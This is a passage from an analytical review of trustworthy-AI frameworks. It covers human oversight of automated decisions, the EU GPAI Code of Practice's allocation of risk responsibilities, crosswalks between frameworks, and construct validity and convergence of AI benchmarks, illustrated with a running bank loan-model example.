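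*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a multidisciplinary framework, suggests why technical surveys seldom give human oversight its own heading. It argues that effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Engineers can make errors easier to detect and build a reliable override, but the overseer's capability also depends on training, workload and fatigue. A benchmark run on a model alone doesn't test the overseer. Oversight also fits awkwardly in a list of system qualities because it is largely a safeguard for when the others fail.

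Oversight can still be measured. The bank could slip 50 applications with known wrong decisions into an officer's queue and count how many she catches. The score would describe the officer and the model together, under that bank's working conditions, so a survey of techniques would have no category for it.

### Whether overseers catch errors

Evidence suggests that people often fail to catch a machine's errors. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act and A Proposed Standardization Framework for Machine Learning Fairness* (2025) reports that people have performed poorly at overseeing algorithmic decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias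 accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

The 45.5% figure is a share of the errors, so it doesn't mean that clinicians accepted wrong answers 45.5% of the time, or that they would have done better without the AI. For example, they might have made 30 errors alone and 20 with the AI, with nine of those 20 coming from trusting it. The clinicians and dermatologists were making diagnoses themselves with AI advice, which is a different job from supervising a system that decides by default. A supervisor who checks only occasionally could plausibly do worse, but these studies don't test that.

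Human overseers can also add errors. Suppose a loan officer reviews a model's 1,000 decisions, corrects 30 of the 100 wrong ones and mistakenly overturns 5% of the 900 right ones. She removes 30 errors and adds 45, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. To improve accuracy while still overturning 5% of the right decisions, she would have to correct at least 46 of the 100 wrong ones.

Better working conditions may help human overseers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that people who must approve every decision come under time pressure and start rubber-stamping. An officer with 200 applications a day has a little over two minutes for each. The paper recommends training overseers on cases where the system is known to be wrong, showing them the system's confidence and limits when they decide, and making sure that overriding it doesn't harm their careers. *Design Considerations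 for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) similarly describes the design of the overseer's job as overlooked. These proposals are sensible, but they rest mostly on principle rather than on results from banks or hospitals that tried them.

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act and A Proposed Standardization Framework for Machine Learning Fairness* notes that one reason to require oversight is that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a human is involved. If the human reviewer rarely catches errors, the organisation using the system gains trust without becoming more trustworthy. The reviewer may also be blamed for errors they had little time to find. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a stricter condition, under which responsibility can be attributed only if someone can trace the system's behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it.

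### Four responsibilities in the EU Code of Practice

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes accountability a rule about who does what inside a company. It applies to companies whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, and its drafters expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Under Commitment 8, companies that sign the Code allocate four responsibilities, and the Code describes a way of allocating them that it presumes to be sufficient.

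| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the risky work, such as a head of research, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management and checking it, including risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products |
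| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit, for example, with outside help where appropriate |

"Oversight" here means supervising managers, as a board committee does, whereas Article 14 uses the word for people supervising a machine, such as a loan officer who can override a model.

If the bank copied this arrangement, its head of lending would own the risks of the loan model. The chief risk officer would monitor them and could not also run lending, since someone with lending targets has a reason to overlook problems. The head of audit would report to the board's risk committee on whether the arrangement worked. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must not retaliate against employees who go to the authorities with well-founded concerns about systemic risk.

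On 28 October 2026, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report interpreting Commitment 8. The report focuses on the four responsibilities, where it finds the greatest need for clarification, and combines legal analysis with best practices from other safety-critical industries to produce priorities and a detailed checklist.

Commitment 8 provides an actor, and the board committee serves as a forum, but both belong to the same company. Novelli and colleagues write that being accountable only to oneself means not being accountable at all. The Code addresses this by involving the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models. Under the *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies document their key decisions on risk and report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption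 of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. To comply, companies therefore need both a responsible officer and the logs.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, notes that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. These powers give it most of what Bovens requires of an accountability forum. Martino Lena objects that companies still decide for themselves what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. A company might therefore answer fully for how it ran a test without having to justify why it stopped testing when it did.

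### A catch-all, or what gives the other aspects force

The main complaint about the word "accountability" is that it has come to cover almost anything good. Bovens compares it to a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and cites a scholar for whom accountability is present when public services are good, cheap and courteous. On that definition, a public service could become more accountable by training its staff to be polite. Lechterman (2022), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, finds that writers on AI also use the word in widely varying ways. The European guidelines are open to this complaint because they treat trade-offs, such as that between fairness and privacy, as part of accountability. Someone should answer for how a trade-off is made, but making it is not itself a form of accountability.

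The other aspects of trustworthy AI have little force without accountability. Novelli and colleagues describe accountability in the European guidelines as a "meta-principle" that ensures compliance with the other requirements. They find the same idea in the GDPR, under which an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it processes data fairly and accurately, among other requirements. If a bank finds that it approves 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B, the figures matter to applicants only if somebody has to justify or close the gap.

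Both sides are partly right, because they mean different things by accountability. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold the organisation to account. The complaint is fair about the virtue, which is hard to tell apart from good behaviour in general. The reply works only for the mechanism, so it supports lists that specify a forum and some consequence much more than lists that only include the word "accountability".

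Consequences are also the part of accountability that European law has settled least for people harmed by AI. A fine under the AI Act would punish the bank without compensating anyone it wrongly refused. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have adapted civil procedure to the evidence problems AI creates, but the Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* predicts that until the high-risk duties apply in late 2027, contracts will determine whether human oversight is real, if anything does, but a refused applicant is not usually a party to the bank's contract with its vendor. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for liability rules after incidents involving AI agents, and the debate now extends to who should answer for harm a system causes during testing, before it is sold.

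## How far the lists match when mapped onto one another

Technical surveys, mechanism lists and ethics guidelines all include something close to accountability, but a bank that meets one list's version may still have more to do to meet another's. People usually compare frameworks with a crosswalk, a table that matches entries in one framework to entries in another. How well two lists seem to match depends heavily on what the table records about each pair of entries.

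### How to make a crosswalk

Cybersecurity teams have long had to follow several overlapping standards, and they have worked out a method for comparing them. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) describe how NIST wants experts to link other documents to its cybersecurity and privacy publications, and expect the method to work for other subjects too.

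The first step in making a crosswalk is to write down who will use it and why, what kinds of entry it compares, in which direction, and how complete it will be. A bank, for example, might decide that its compliance officers need to know which European requirements the engineers' tests help to meet. The level of detail also matters, because ten broad headings are quick to map but not very useful, while a thousand detailed ones may take too long.

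The second step is choosing what to record about each pair of entries. One option is to use four relations from set theory, plus a fifth for entries with nothing in common. The last column below follows from the definitions.

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | What a bank that has met A knows about B |
|---|---|---|
| Same | A and B cover the same things | It has met B |
| Broader | A covers everything in B and more | It has met B |
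| Narrower | B covers everything in A and more | It has met part of B |
| Partly overlapping | Each covers something the other does not | It has met part of B |

The third step is to compare the pairs and record a reason for each judgement. Scarfone and colleagues suggest starting with a sample and asking other experts to review it, because one person's assumptions can easily shape the whole table.

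The mapper also has to decide whether to compare the wording of two entries, their meaning, or the results of carrying them out. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has an entry about managing the credentials of authorised "users", and its Privacy Framework has nearly the same sentence about "individuals". The two entries overlap only partly in wording, but they have the same meaning if both documents use the two words for the same people.

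### What a tick leaves out

Many crosswalks record only that two entries are related, usually with a tick or a bare reference. These tables are fine as first drafts or as pointers to further reading. A crosswalk that grades how closely entries match can be reduced to ticks by deleting a column, but adding grades to a table of ticks means comparing all the entries again.

Suppose the bank has checked that its model approves men and women at similar rates. A crosswalk has a tick between "fairness" in the engineers' list and "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" in the European guidelines, so a compliance officer could reasonably conclude that the bank has done all the fairness checks it needs. If the table had "narrower" instead of a tick, she would know to look for what the engineers' list leaves out, and would find that nobody had checked whether blind applicants can use the form.

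Ticks also can't be safely chained. The survey by Li and colleagues treats explainability and transparency as separate aspects, but both correspond to the European transparency requirement. Someone who followed the ticks from explainability to the European requirement and back to transparency would wrongly conclude that the two aspects are the same. Graded relations such as "part of" make this mistake easier to spot, because two things can each be part of a third without having anything in common.

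Some differences fit none of the four relations. Dhiman objects to tables that line up the AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 (a standard for how an organisation manages its AI) as if they were largely interchangeable. The Act regulates particular systems and the companies that supply or use them, while the ISO/IEC standard covers an organisation's internal processes. A bank could be certified under the standard and still have a loan model that breaks the law. Dhiman calls it a "category error" to treat the certificate as proof of legal compliance, however closely the topics match.

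### Eight aspects and seven requirements

Of the eight aspects in the survey by Li and colleagues, two, five or seven match the seven European requirements, depending on the rule used. Transparency and accountability have exactly the same heading as a requirement. Robustness, fairness and privacy also match if one shared word is enough. Counting sub-headings adds explainability, which is under transparency, and reproducibility, which is under technical robustness and safety. Generalisation has no match under any of these rules.

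The next table grades the matches by meaning.

| Aspect | Closest European requirement | Relation of aspect to requirement | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency | Narrower | The requirement includes explainability |
| Accountability | Accountability | Partly overlapping | Only the requirement includes redress; only the aspect includes an evaluation of all the other aspects |
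| Robustness | Technical robustness and safety | Narrower | The requirement adds fallback plans |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Narrower | The requirement adds accessibility and participation by stakeholders |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Narrower | The requirement adds the quality of data |
| Explainability | Transparency | Narrower | The requirement adds traceability and communication |
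| Reproducibility | Technical robustness and safety | Narrower | The requirement covers much more than repeatable results |

None of the seven matches is labelled "same", not even the two with identical headings. For accountability, Li and colleagues want the people behind a system to justify its design and operation as aligned with human values. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* summarises the European requirement as calling for mechanisms that ensure responsibility and accountability for systems and their outcomes. A bank could justify the design of its system well and still give a refused applicant no way to have a wrong decision changed.

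Some of these grades are debatable, including the one for reproducibility. Li and colleagues describe a higher degree of reproducibility, in which researchers get the same result with different code or data. If the European guidelines require only that a system behave the same way under the same conditions, the grade would be "partly overlapping" rather than "narrower".

The European guidelines don't list generalisation by name, but it corresponds to accuracy, a sub-heading of their robustness requirement, because generalisation concerns accuracy on new data.

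In the other direction, five of the seven European requirements have a counterpart among the eight aspects, but human agency and oversight, and societal and environmental well-being, do not. These gaps are more serious, because none of the eight definitions covers a loan officer's power to overrule the model or the electricity the model uses. The European Commission's expert group, by contrast, wants AI systems to support human agency and not to limit or misguide people's autonomy. The survey does use the word "sustainable" in its section on generalisation, but only about the effort of collecting and labelling data.

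The lists match less well at the level of sub-headings. The seven requirements have 23 sub-headings, and on a generous reading the eight definitions touch on about 11 of them. Six of the other 12 belong to the two unmatched requirements. The remaining six are fallback plans, data quality, accessibility, stakeholder participation, trade-offs and redress. Li and colleagues discuss several of these elsewhere in the survey, but not in any aspect's definition. One could therefore report the match between the same two documents as 88% (seven of eight aspects), 71% (five of seven requirements) or 48% (11 of 23 sub-headings).

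### What policymakers and researchers write about

Even a careful crosswalk doesn't show how much attention each entry gets or whether people use its name as the list defines it. *Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024) studied both questions by comparing ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States with 322,209 research papers from 2010 to 2021.

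The researchers started with about 184 million documents and used a classifier to pick out 2.3 million on AI. They then kept those with at least one of 13 terms, mainly from NIST's framework, in the title or abstract. For each term, they reviewed by hand the 50 most cited papers from 2021, 650 in total.

The policy documents consistently used six terms: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The most frequent terms in the research papers were reliability, robustness, safety, security and bias, so only security was prominent in both. In 2021, reliability appeared in 14,812 papers and accountability in 276.

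Many of the papers used these words in other senses. Nearly two-thirds of the "bias" abstracts referred to inductive bias or to a model's "weights and biases", which are adjustable numbers inside it. About a third of the reliability papers used AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. Eight of the 50 security papers mentioned security only in passing, for example by citing food security as a reason to monitor crops. One resilience paper was about using AI to monitor pigs.

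Raw counts therefore exaggerate how much research there is on trustworthy AI, but even if only half of the reliability papers were about reliable AI, that half would still outnumber all the accountability papers by about 27 to one. Most of the accountability papers examined the concept or its importance, whereas papers on the other terms usually proposed or tested something.

Toney-Wails and colleagues conclude that there is broad agreement on what the terms mean and that the remaining differences are small enough to overcome. They find the gap in frequency more noticeable because it suggests that the two communities are working on different aspects. The hand review gives some support to the first conclusion. Most of the papers on privacy, fairness and transparency used those words in roughly NIST's sense, and all five governments want people to know when they are dealing with a system that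 uses AI to make decisions, though Canada exempts the systems with the least impact.

Some differences in the same study would also matter to an applicant. Canada's documents treat fairness as procedural, including an impartial decision-maker, a chance to be heard and reasons for the decision, and they do not discuss discrimination. Japan's documents name characteristics to protect, such as race and gender. Two regulators could both endorse fairness while one checks whether the applicant got a hearing and the other checks whether her group did worse. All the countries except Japan expect people affected by a decision to receive an explanation, and only the United States mentions intellectual property in connection with privacy.

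The study's design probably makes agreement look stronger than it is. The five countries all follow the OECD's recommendation on AI, and the researchers deliberately chose close allies of the United States. Because the search used NIST's terms, papers on human oversight or environmental harm counted only if they also contained one of the 13 terms. The researchers also relied mainly on NIST's definitions to judge whether a word was used in the expected way. The documents were all in English, and the most cited papers are not necessarily typical.

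The counts also end in 2021, before ChatGPT, so they can't reflect the later growth of research on language models. A newer count covers the tools in the OECD's catalogue instead of papers. In July 2025, transparency was their most common objective. Technical work may have moved closer to what policymakers want, but a catalogue of tools for applying the OECD's principles would attract transparency tools anyway.

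### Merging definitions or measuring the overlap

When people use the same words differently, they can agree on shared definitions. The first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* covers 65 terms. For many of them, experts compared a European and an American definition, then chose one or combined the two.

This worked well for "model validation", where the experts adopted an existing ISO/IEC definition. It worked less well for "adversarial machine learning". The European definition describes an input designed to fool a model, and the American one describes the study of such attacks and how to resist them. The final definition combines the two, so a vendor that advertises experience with adversarial machine learning could still mean either attacking models or defending them.

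Combining definitions can also remove an important detail. The American definition of differential privacy includes ε, which sets the strength of the protection, but the combined definition leaves it out. Two companies could therefore both meet the combined definition while giving their customers very different levels of protection.

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's list leaves out terms that lawmakers were still defining, and the Council says it does not aim for complete harmonisation. For "trustworthy AI", the introduction gives the three European components (lawful, ethical and robust) and NIST's seven characteristics without matching the two sets. The Council called the list preliminary and invited comments from experts, but comments do not test whether regulators who use the list understand each other better.

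CLTC's *Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence*, from a cybersecurity centre at the University of California, Berkeley, breaks trustworthiness into properties, arranges them by stage of the life cycle and connects them to international standards. The bank's engineers could use it to see which properties to consider while collecting data and which to leave until the model is running. But sorting by stage doesn't show whether two properties are distinct, and there seems to be no evidence yet on whether teams that use the taxonomy miss fewer problems.

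In *Representation of Trustworthiness Components in AI Systems*, Manziuk, Barmak and colleagues tried to measure how much the components overlap. They split the definitions of 11 components, such as transparency, privacy and resilience, into elements. For pairs of components, they then estimated how much of the first definition the second also covers. They report an average overlap of about 67%.

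In their main example, this number depends heavily on which elements count as matching. They split transparency into explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure, and judge that the first three concern the transfer of information, as explainability does. This gives an overlap of 75%. But they also write that disclosure aims to convey information, which would raise the overlap to 100%. A stricter reader could count only the element called explainability and get 25%. The result also depends on the direction of comparison, because explainability could lie entirely within transparency while making up only a quarter of it.

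The definitions and the choice of pairs may raise the average too. The definition of transparency comes from the review by Jobin and colleagues, whose transparency cluster included explainability, so some overlap was certain. Eleven components make 55 possible pairs, but Manziuk and colleagues discuss only seven of these pairs. Most of the seven look closely related, such as resilience and robustness. If the average covers only those seven, it is a poor measure of overlap across the whole list.

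The paper describes its overlap estimates as indicative and partly subjective. It also proposes a formal model in which an AI agent's action counts as trustworthy only if it scores above a threshold on all 11 components. The experiment covers only the overlap estimates, so it is unclear how to score an action on "freedom and autonomy", or whether the model would help a real system. Where components overlap, a single fault would also count several times.

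### Keeping the differences on record

Two proposals from 2026 keep the existing frameworks and try to record the relations between them more carefully. The first is *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, from the AI auditing company Eticas. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) sort 70 kinds of risk and map them to 18 frameworks, including the AI Act and NIST's framework. They handle overlap with a practical rule that is clearer than any in most lists of trustworthy AI: they split a risk that needs two different test methods, and merge two risks that auditors would always test together.

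The taxonomy grades its matches with other frameworks as exact, close, broader, narrower or related. The entry on worse outcomes for protected groups has nine close matches and one match to a broader category. One of the close matches is with an ISO/IEC control under which organisations carry out an impact assessment. Galdon Clavell and colleagues don't call this match exact because a harm and an activity are different kinds of thing, but that seems a good reason not to call it close either. They also grade the AI Act's ban on social scoring as a close match, although they describe it as "distinct and narrower".

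Summarising a graded scheme can also remove some of its detail. The taxonomy's own overview uses one letter for exact and close matches and another for all weaker matches. This is more informative than a tick, but a reader of the overview still can't tell whether a weaker match is broader or narrower.

The taxonomy's best feature is its policy of recording a gap when nothing fits, which its creators call "named gaps over weak matches". They compared it with NIST's 12 risk areas for generative AI and found that it covers seven directly and four partially. They report the twelfth, intellectual property, as a gap, where a tick-box crosswalk would probably have shown a doubtful match, and tell users to find another framework for it.

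Galdon Clavell and colleagues also tested part of the taxonomy, using published results from the *DecodingTrust* benchmark. When researchers put email addresses into the input of a 2023 version of GPT-4, it revealed them in 0% of trials with no example of a leak, 51% after one example and 84% after three. The method converted these figures into severity scores, which gave the lowest grade, E. It records the worst result instead of the average because an average would hide how quickly the model's protection fails.

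The exercise shows by example how to get from a named risk to a grade, which few taxonomies do. But it reuses old public results instead of auditing a live system, and Eticas has run the whole procedure in only two of the taxonomy's ten categories. The paper discloses that Eticas sells audits and keeps most of its grading thresholds private. The exercise didn't test the mappings, so it remains unknown whether independent auditors would grade the ten matches the same way.

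The second proposal, Dhiman's unified taxonomy, links the AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 through eight domains, such as human oversight and data governance. An entry in one framework can correspond to several in another, so the bank would keep a single set of bias tests and link it to every provision it helps to meet. The taxonomy has no separate domain for fairness and covers it mainly under data governance.

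When the frameworks disagree, Dhiman wants organisations to record each result instead of averaging them. A credit-scoring model is high-risk under the AI Act because of its purpose, even if the bank using it concludes under NIST's framework that little risk remains. The bank would keep both findings on file and would still have to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

Dhiman works through two examples, a credit-scoring system and a tool that helps radiologists decide which scans to read first, but describes the taxonomy as conceptual and not yet validated in the field. Dhiman proposes applying it next to a range of real systems and measuring how much duplicated work it removes, and how many gaps it finds, compared with running a separate programme for each framework. A simpler first test would be to give two compliance officers the same pair of documents and see how often they record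 the same relation.

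## What the differences do to research

A compliance officer working with poorly matched frameworks may run the same check twice or miss one entirely. Researchers who use words like "fair" and "transparent" in different senses can also overlook one another's papers and misread one another's results. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but others are supported mainly by argument.

### Which papers a review finds

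A systematic review begins with a search string, the combination of words that a paper must contain to be considered. McCormack and Bendechache searched Google Scholar for papers with at least one term from each of these groups:

- "Machine Learning", "Artificial Intelligence", "Supervised Learning" or "NLP" (natural language processing)
- "Framework", "Scoring", "Algorithm" or "Rating"
- "Bias", "Fairness", "Trust", "Explainability", "Ethics", "Governance" or "Transparency"

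In *Exploring trustworthy artificial intelligence and its stakeholders*, Hussain, Koutsikouri and Ljungberg searched for "stakeholder" or a variant of it, together with a broad term such as "trustworthy AI", "responsible AI", "explainable AI" or "ethical principle". The table applies both search strings to four invented titles, as if only titles were searched.

| Invented title | McCormack and Bendechache's string | Hussain and colleagues' string |
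|---|---|---|
| A machine learning algorithm that reduces bias in lending | Found | Missed |
| What stakeholders expect of responsible AI | Missed | Found |
| A transparency framework for stakeholders in explainable AI and machine learning | Found | Found |
| A machine learning algorithm that protects borrowers' privacy | Missed | Missed |

The first search returned 971 papers, and the review drew on 63 publications, including 14 that the researchers found by following citations. The second search returned 896 records, and Hussain and colleagues reviewed 20 papers, including two found the same way. Only two of the 20 mainly used the term "trustworthy AI", while six used "explainable AI" and four "responsible AI".

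These numbers illustrate the effect of vocabulary but don't measure it, because the two reviews also differed in their questions, databases and dates. Hussain and colleagues excluded purely computational papers, so they would have rejected the one on bias in lending even if their search had found it. A proper test would run both search strings on the same database and count the papers that both return.

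A search string can also influence a review's conclusions. McCormack and Bendechache report that fairness is the most researched of the seven European principles and that evaluating privacy is not widely researched. But their string includes "fairness" and "bias" and leaves out "privacy", so part of that gap may come from the search. The string can't explain the whole gap, since it also leaves out "robustness" and "safety", and they still found many metrics for those. The count by Toney-Wails and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it mainly used NIST's terms.

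Reviews of guidelines have the same problem. Hussain and colleagues compare 14 frameworks and class four as trustworthy AI, four as ethical AI, three as responsible AI, and one each as human-centric, explainable and beneficial AI. A survey limited to the first class would include the European guidelines but not UNESCO's recommendation, which they class as ethical AI. Two surveys of "trustworthy AI" may therefore disagree about what it requires only because they cover different documents.

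### Whether a test measures what its name says

Fairness and robustness are what social scientists call constructs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct, unlike a person's height, can't be measured directly. Researchers have to choose something measurable to stand in for it. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is named for.

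Suppose a bank wants a language model to help assess loans, and the vendor reports a score of 98% on a "fairness benchmark" made up of questions about whether various stereotypes are true. The model could answer nearly all of them correctly and still recommend loans less often for women than for men with the same finances. The score would be accurate, but it would measure something much narrower than the fairness the bank cares about.

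For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. About 53% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

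These percentages are approximate because classifying a paper took judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A benchmark without evidence of validity may still be good, but its users have less reason to believe so.

In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers worry too much about whether they have applied a method correctly and too little about what they are applying it to. Their example is "hallucination", which researchers have used for output that is nonsensical, contains factual errors, does not appear in the input or does not appear in the training data. A model that correctly adds a well-known fact to a summary would be hallucinating if the word means output that does not appear in the input, but not if it means output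 that contains factual errors.

Olteanu and colleagues recommend three habits that a bank's engineers could apply to fairness in lending. The first is conceptual clarity, which means saying which idea of fairness they mean, such as equal treatment of people who would repay. The second is making that idea specific enough to measure, for example by requiring approval rates for those people to differ by no more than two percentage points between men and women. The third is terminological rigour, which means choosing a name that doesn't suggest something else. "Equal opportunity within two points" would do, but "non-discriminatory" would suggest a legal conclusion that the test can't support. Their position paper argues for these habits but doesn't measure how much they help.

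### Benchmarks that share a label

If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Social scientists call this convergent validity. Discriminant validity means that a bias benchmark's rankings should be less similar to those from tests of something else, such as reasoning.

A common measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's correlation. For n models without ties,

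ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose one test ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. If a second test ranks the same models 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8, which is close agreement. If a third ranks them 3, 5, 1, 2, 4, then Σd² is 22 and ρ is −0.1, so knowing a model's place on the first test says almost nothing about its place on the third.

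Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, mostly ranked models similarly, but those of the same safety concept often did not. For bias and refusal (declining harmful requests), many correlations were close to zero or negative. A bank that chose the model rated least biased on one test might therefore be choosing one rated among the most biased on another.

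The accuracy score on BBQ, a set of questions about social situations, is widely reported as a measure of bias but seems to measure reasoning instead. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. On average, the score's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

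The fairness test in *DecodingTrust* may give a worse score to a model that knows more about real income inequality. The test asks a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as age, education, race and gender, and penalises it if the predictions differ between groups. The researchers found that rankings on this test correlated negatively with knowledge benchmarks, and more strongly than they correlated with other bias benchmarks.

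A benchmark's design can affect its results more than its subject does. BBQ's results for gender were more like its results for race than like another benchmark's results for gender. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. When the analysis grouped the benchmarks only by whether another language model graded them, a shared concept no longer predicted similar rankings.

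The bias benchmarks may still be well made. Desai and colleagues grouped them under broad labels, and "bias" may cover several real but largely unrelated problems. The analysis also doesn't remove the effect of general ability, which could make unrelated tests agree. But whether the tests are bad or the label is broad, a buyer can't substitute one "bias score" for another.

### Legal requirements without a test

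In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated the AI Act's requirements into technical ones where they could, turned these into benchmarks, and tested 12 language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Some of the gaps in their results are among the most informative findings.

| Subject | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | They found no requirement that applied to a model on its own | None |
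| Accountability | The Act lists it as a principle but does not define it | None |
| Explainability | No adequate tools existed to explain a model's output or to measure how explainable it was | None |
| Corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome) | It had no clear technical definition or benchmark | None |
| Suitability of training data | They had tests but no access to the data | None |
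| Interpretability | They tested whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy | A score for something narrower |
| Protection of users' privacy | The test found no memorised personal data in any model | 1 for every model |
| Traceability | No model came with a built-in watermark to identify its text | 0 for every model |

The interpretability test shows how a heading can come to mean something narrower. A model passes if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. That would help a loan officer decide when to double-check the model, but it wouldn't help her understand why it called an applicant risky. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that the test misses parts of interpretability.

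The perfect privacy scores are more likely to mislead. A score of 1 could mean that a model had memorised no personal data or that the test couldn't find it. The researchers attribute the perfect scores to the limits of current benchmarks. They lacked most of the models' training data, so they checked the models for personal details from a public collection of text instead. All 12 models got 0.99 or 1.00 for "Privacy and Data Governance" overall, and a reader who saw only that column might conclude that developers had solved privacy.

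The suite also uses BBQ for bias and the *DecodingTrust* test for fairness, so the later findings by Desai and colleagues are relevant to it too, although the BBQ finding concerns that test's accuracy score and not its separate bias score. Guldimann and colleagues stress that their suite is not official auditing software and present the gaps as a reason for more research. Some of the tools have improved since 2024, but better tools would not fill every gap, because a test of a model alone can't establish whether a bank has put a competent person in charge of it.

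### What researchers measure and companies mention

McCormack and Bendechache checked which of the seven European principles have metrics, by which they mean numbers typically calculated from interactions with a system.

| Metrics available | Principles |
|---|---|
| A number of them | Fairness; technical robustness and safety |
| A handful | Privacy and data governance; transparency |
| None | Human agency and oversight; accountability; societal and environmental well-being |

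A principle without a metric can still have a method of evaluation. *Ethical AI Governance* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) sorted methods from 34 papers into conceptual, manual, semi-automated and automated ones. Every principle had at least one method, but the most common were conceptual proposals, which were either untested or short on practical detail. The fully automated methods covered either fairness and compliance or trust and safety. The methods for transparency were mostly questionnaires, such as an index of 100 indicators used to compare companies including OpenAI and Meta.

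The two researchers want metrics for all seven principles because they doubt that manual assessment can cope with complex systems. That seems reasonable for robustness, but less so for accountability, where the useful evidence is about an organisation. The categories are also consistent with *TrustLLM*'s decision not to score accountability, partly because both focus on what can be measured by interacting with a system. They are therefore not fully independent evidence of neglect.

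Company documents show a similar imbalance, at least in their wording. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) counts words associated with responsible AI in technical documents from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. "Safety" and "safe" appeared 184 times, "accountability" and related words seven times, and "human rights" not at all. All the keywords together appeared 391 times in about 98,000 words, or 0.4% of the text, which the paper mistakenly gives as .004%.

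Word counts can't show what a word means in its sentence. The count of seven for "accountability" includes any use of "account" or "accounted", even in a sentence about what accounted for an error. The count for "responsible" includes "responsiveness", which could refer to a chatbot's speed. Of the 53 uses of "open", 34 come from DeepSeek, and many of those may describe open-source models.

The count also misses relevant passages that use other words. The keywords don't include "bias", "robust" or "security", so a company could write ten pages about reducing bias without adding to the total. Frequent use of a word also doesn't show that a company acts on the idea. Aaronson and Moreno accept that technical documents aren't written to explain responsibility. They learned more about accountability by reading the companies' websites, including xAI's. None of the four companies said who on the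 staff, in management or on the board was accountable for responsible AI.

### Conflicts that depend on a definition

Papers often report that improving one aspect of trustworthiness harms another. For example, whether fairness reduces accuracy depends on the fairness metric. A perfect loan model that approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B satisfies equal opportunity with 100% accuracy, because it approves everyone who would repay. If the bank instead approved half of each group to satisfy statistical parity, it would get 100 of its 1,000 decisions wrong, reducing accuracy to 90%.

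One researcher could therefore report that fairness reduces accuracy by ten percentage points, another that it does not reduce it at all, and both could be right about the same model and applicants. The size of the loss also depends on whether it is measured in accuracy or profit. McCormack and Bendechache cite a study of credit scoring which found that lenders could become fairer at relatively little cost to profit. Profit can fall by much less than accuracy if the extra mistakes are on small loans.

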